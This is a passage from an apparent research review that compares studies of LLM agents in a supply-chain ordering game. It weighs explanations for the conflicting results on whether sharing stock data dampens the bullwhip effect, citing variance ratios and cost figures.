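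The choice of model is an unlikely explanation. Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B both ordered more steadily with shared data in the partial-sharing experiment, but neither did so significantly in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. The larger Qwen 2.5-72B has also produced both kinds of result. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gave it information about its partners, and its bullwhip measure fell from 13.78 to 4.45 in one comparison and from 23.07 to 10.73 in another. That measure is a ratio of standard deviations. The equivalent amplification ratios, which use variances, fell from about 190 to 20 and from about 532 to 115.

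Long and colleagues' results may differ from the others because their agents did not know that purchases would rise, so a sales figure gave them the information they most needed. Agents who already know the distribution of demand have more to learn from their neighbours' stock. But differences in what agents knew about demand can't explain why the other two studies in the table disagree, since both used the same known demand.

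Those two gave their agents different goals, and sharing worked better for the agents told to minimise their own cost. It is unclear why that goal would make stock data more useful, and the differences in wording between Jiang and colleagues' prompts, discussed earlier, may have mattered more. When Long and colleagues rephrased the goal from minimising total cost to minimising a weighted average of backlog and storage costs, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 44%. They call the effect on advanced models negligible, but their appendix shows that GPT-5 mini's cost rose by 22%, a larger change than sharing demand produced.

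The way the information was presented is the most promising explanation. Both studies with poor results combined stock and supply line in a single figure, at least in some tests, so agents could not tell from it whether a neighbour was currently short of goods. Jiang and colleagues showed agents stock and backlog and had them reason step by step before ordering, whereas Long and colleagues told theirs to give the order first. Long and colleagues' prompt also has an optional slot for supply-line data, so in some of their tests agents may have received more information about their own orders than about their neighbours'.

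The studies also measured different things, so both findings could be true of the same chain. A stage's orders can become steadier while its amplification ratio rises, as with the neutral agents described earlier. Long and colleagues don't say which measure they used when they found that stock data made the bullwhip effect worse.

A direct test would give the same models the same customers and vary the goal and the format of the stock data separately. It should also measure cost, because current models' orders may already have little variance to remove. In normal weather in the typhoon experiment, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every stage, on average, without shared stock data. Yet the Opus and Sonnet chains cost 44% and 77% more than the order-up-to rule, mainly because they held too much stock.
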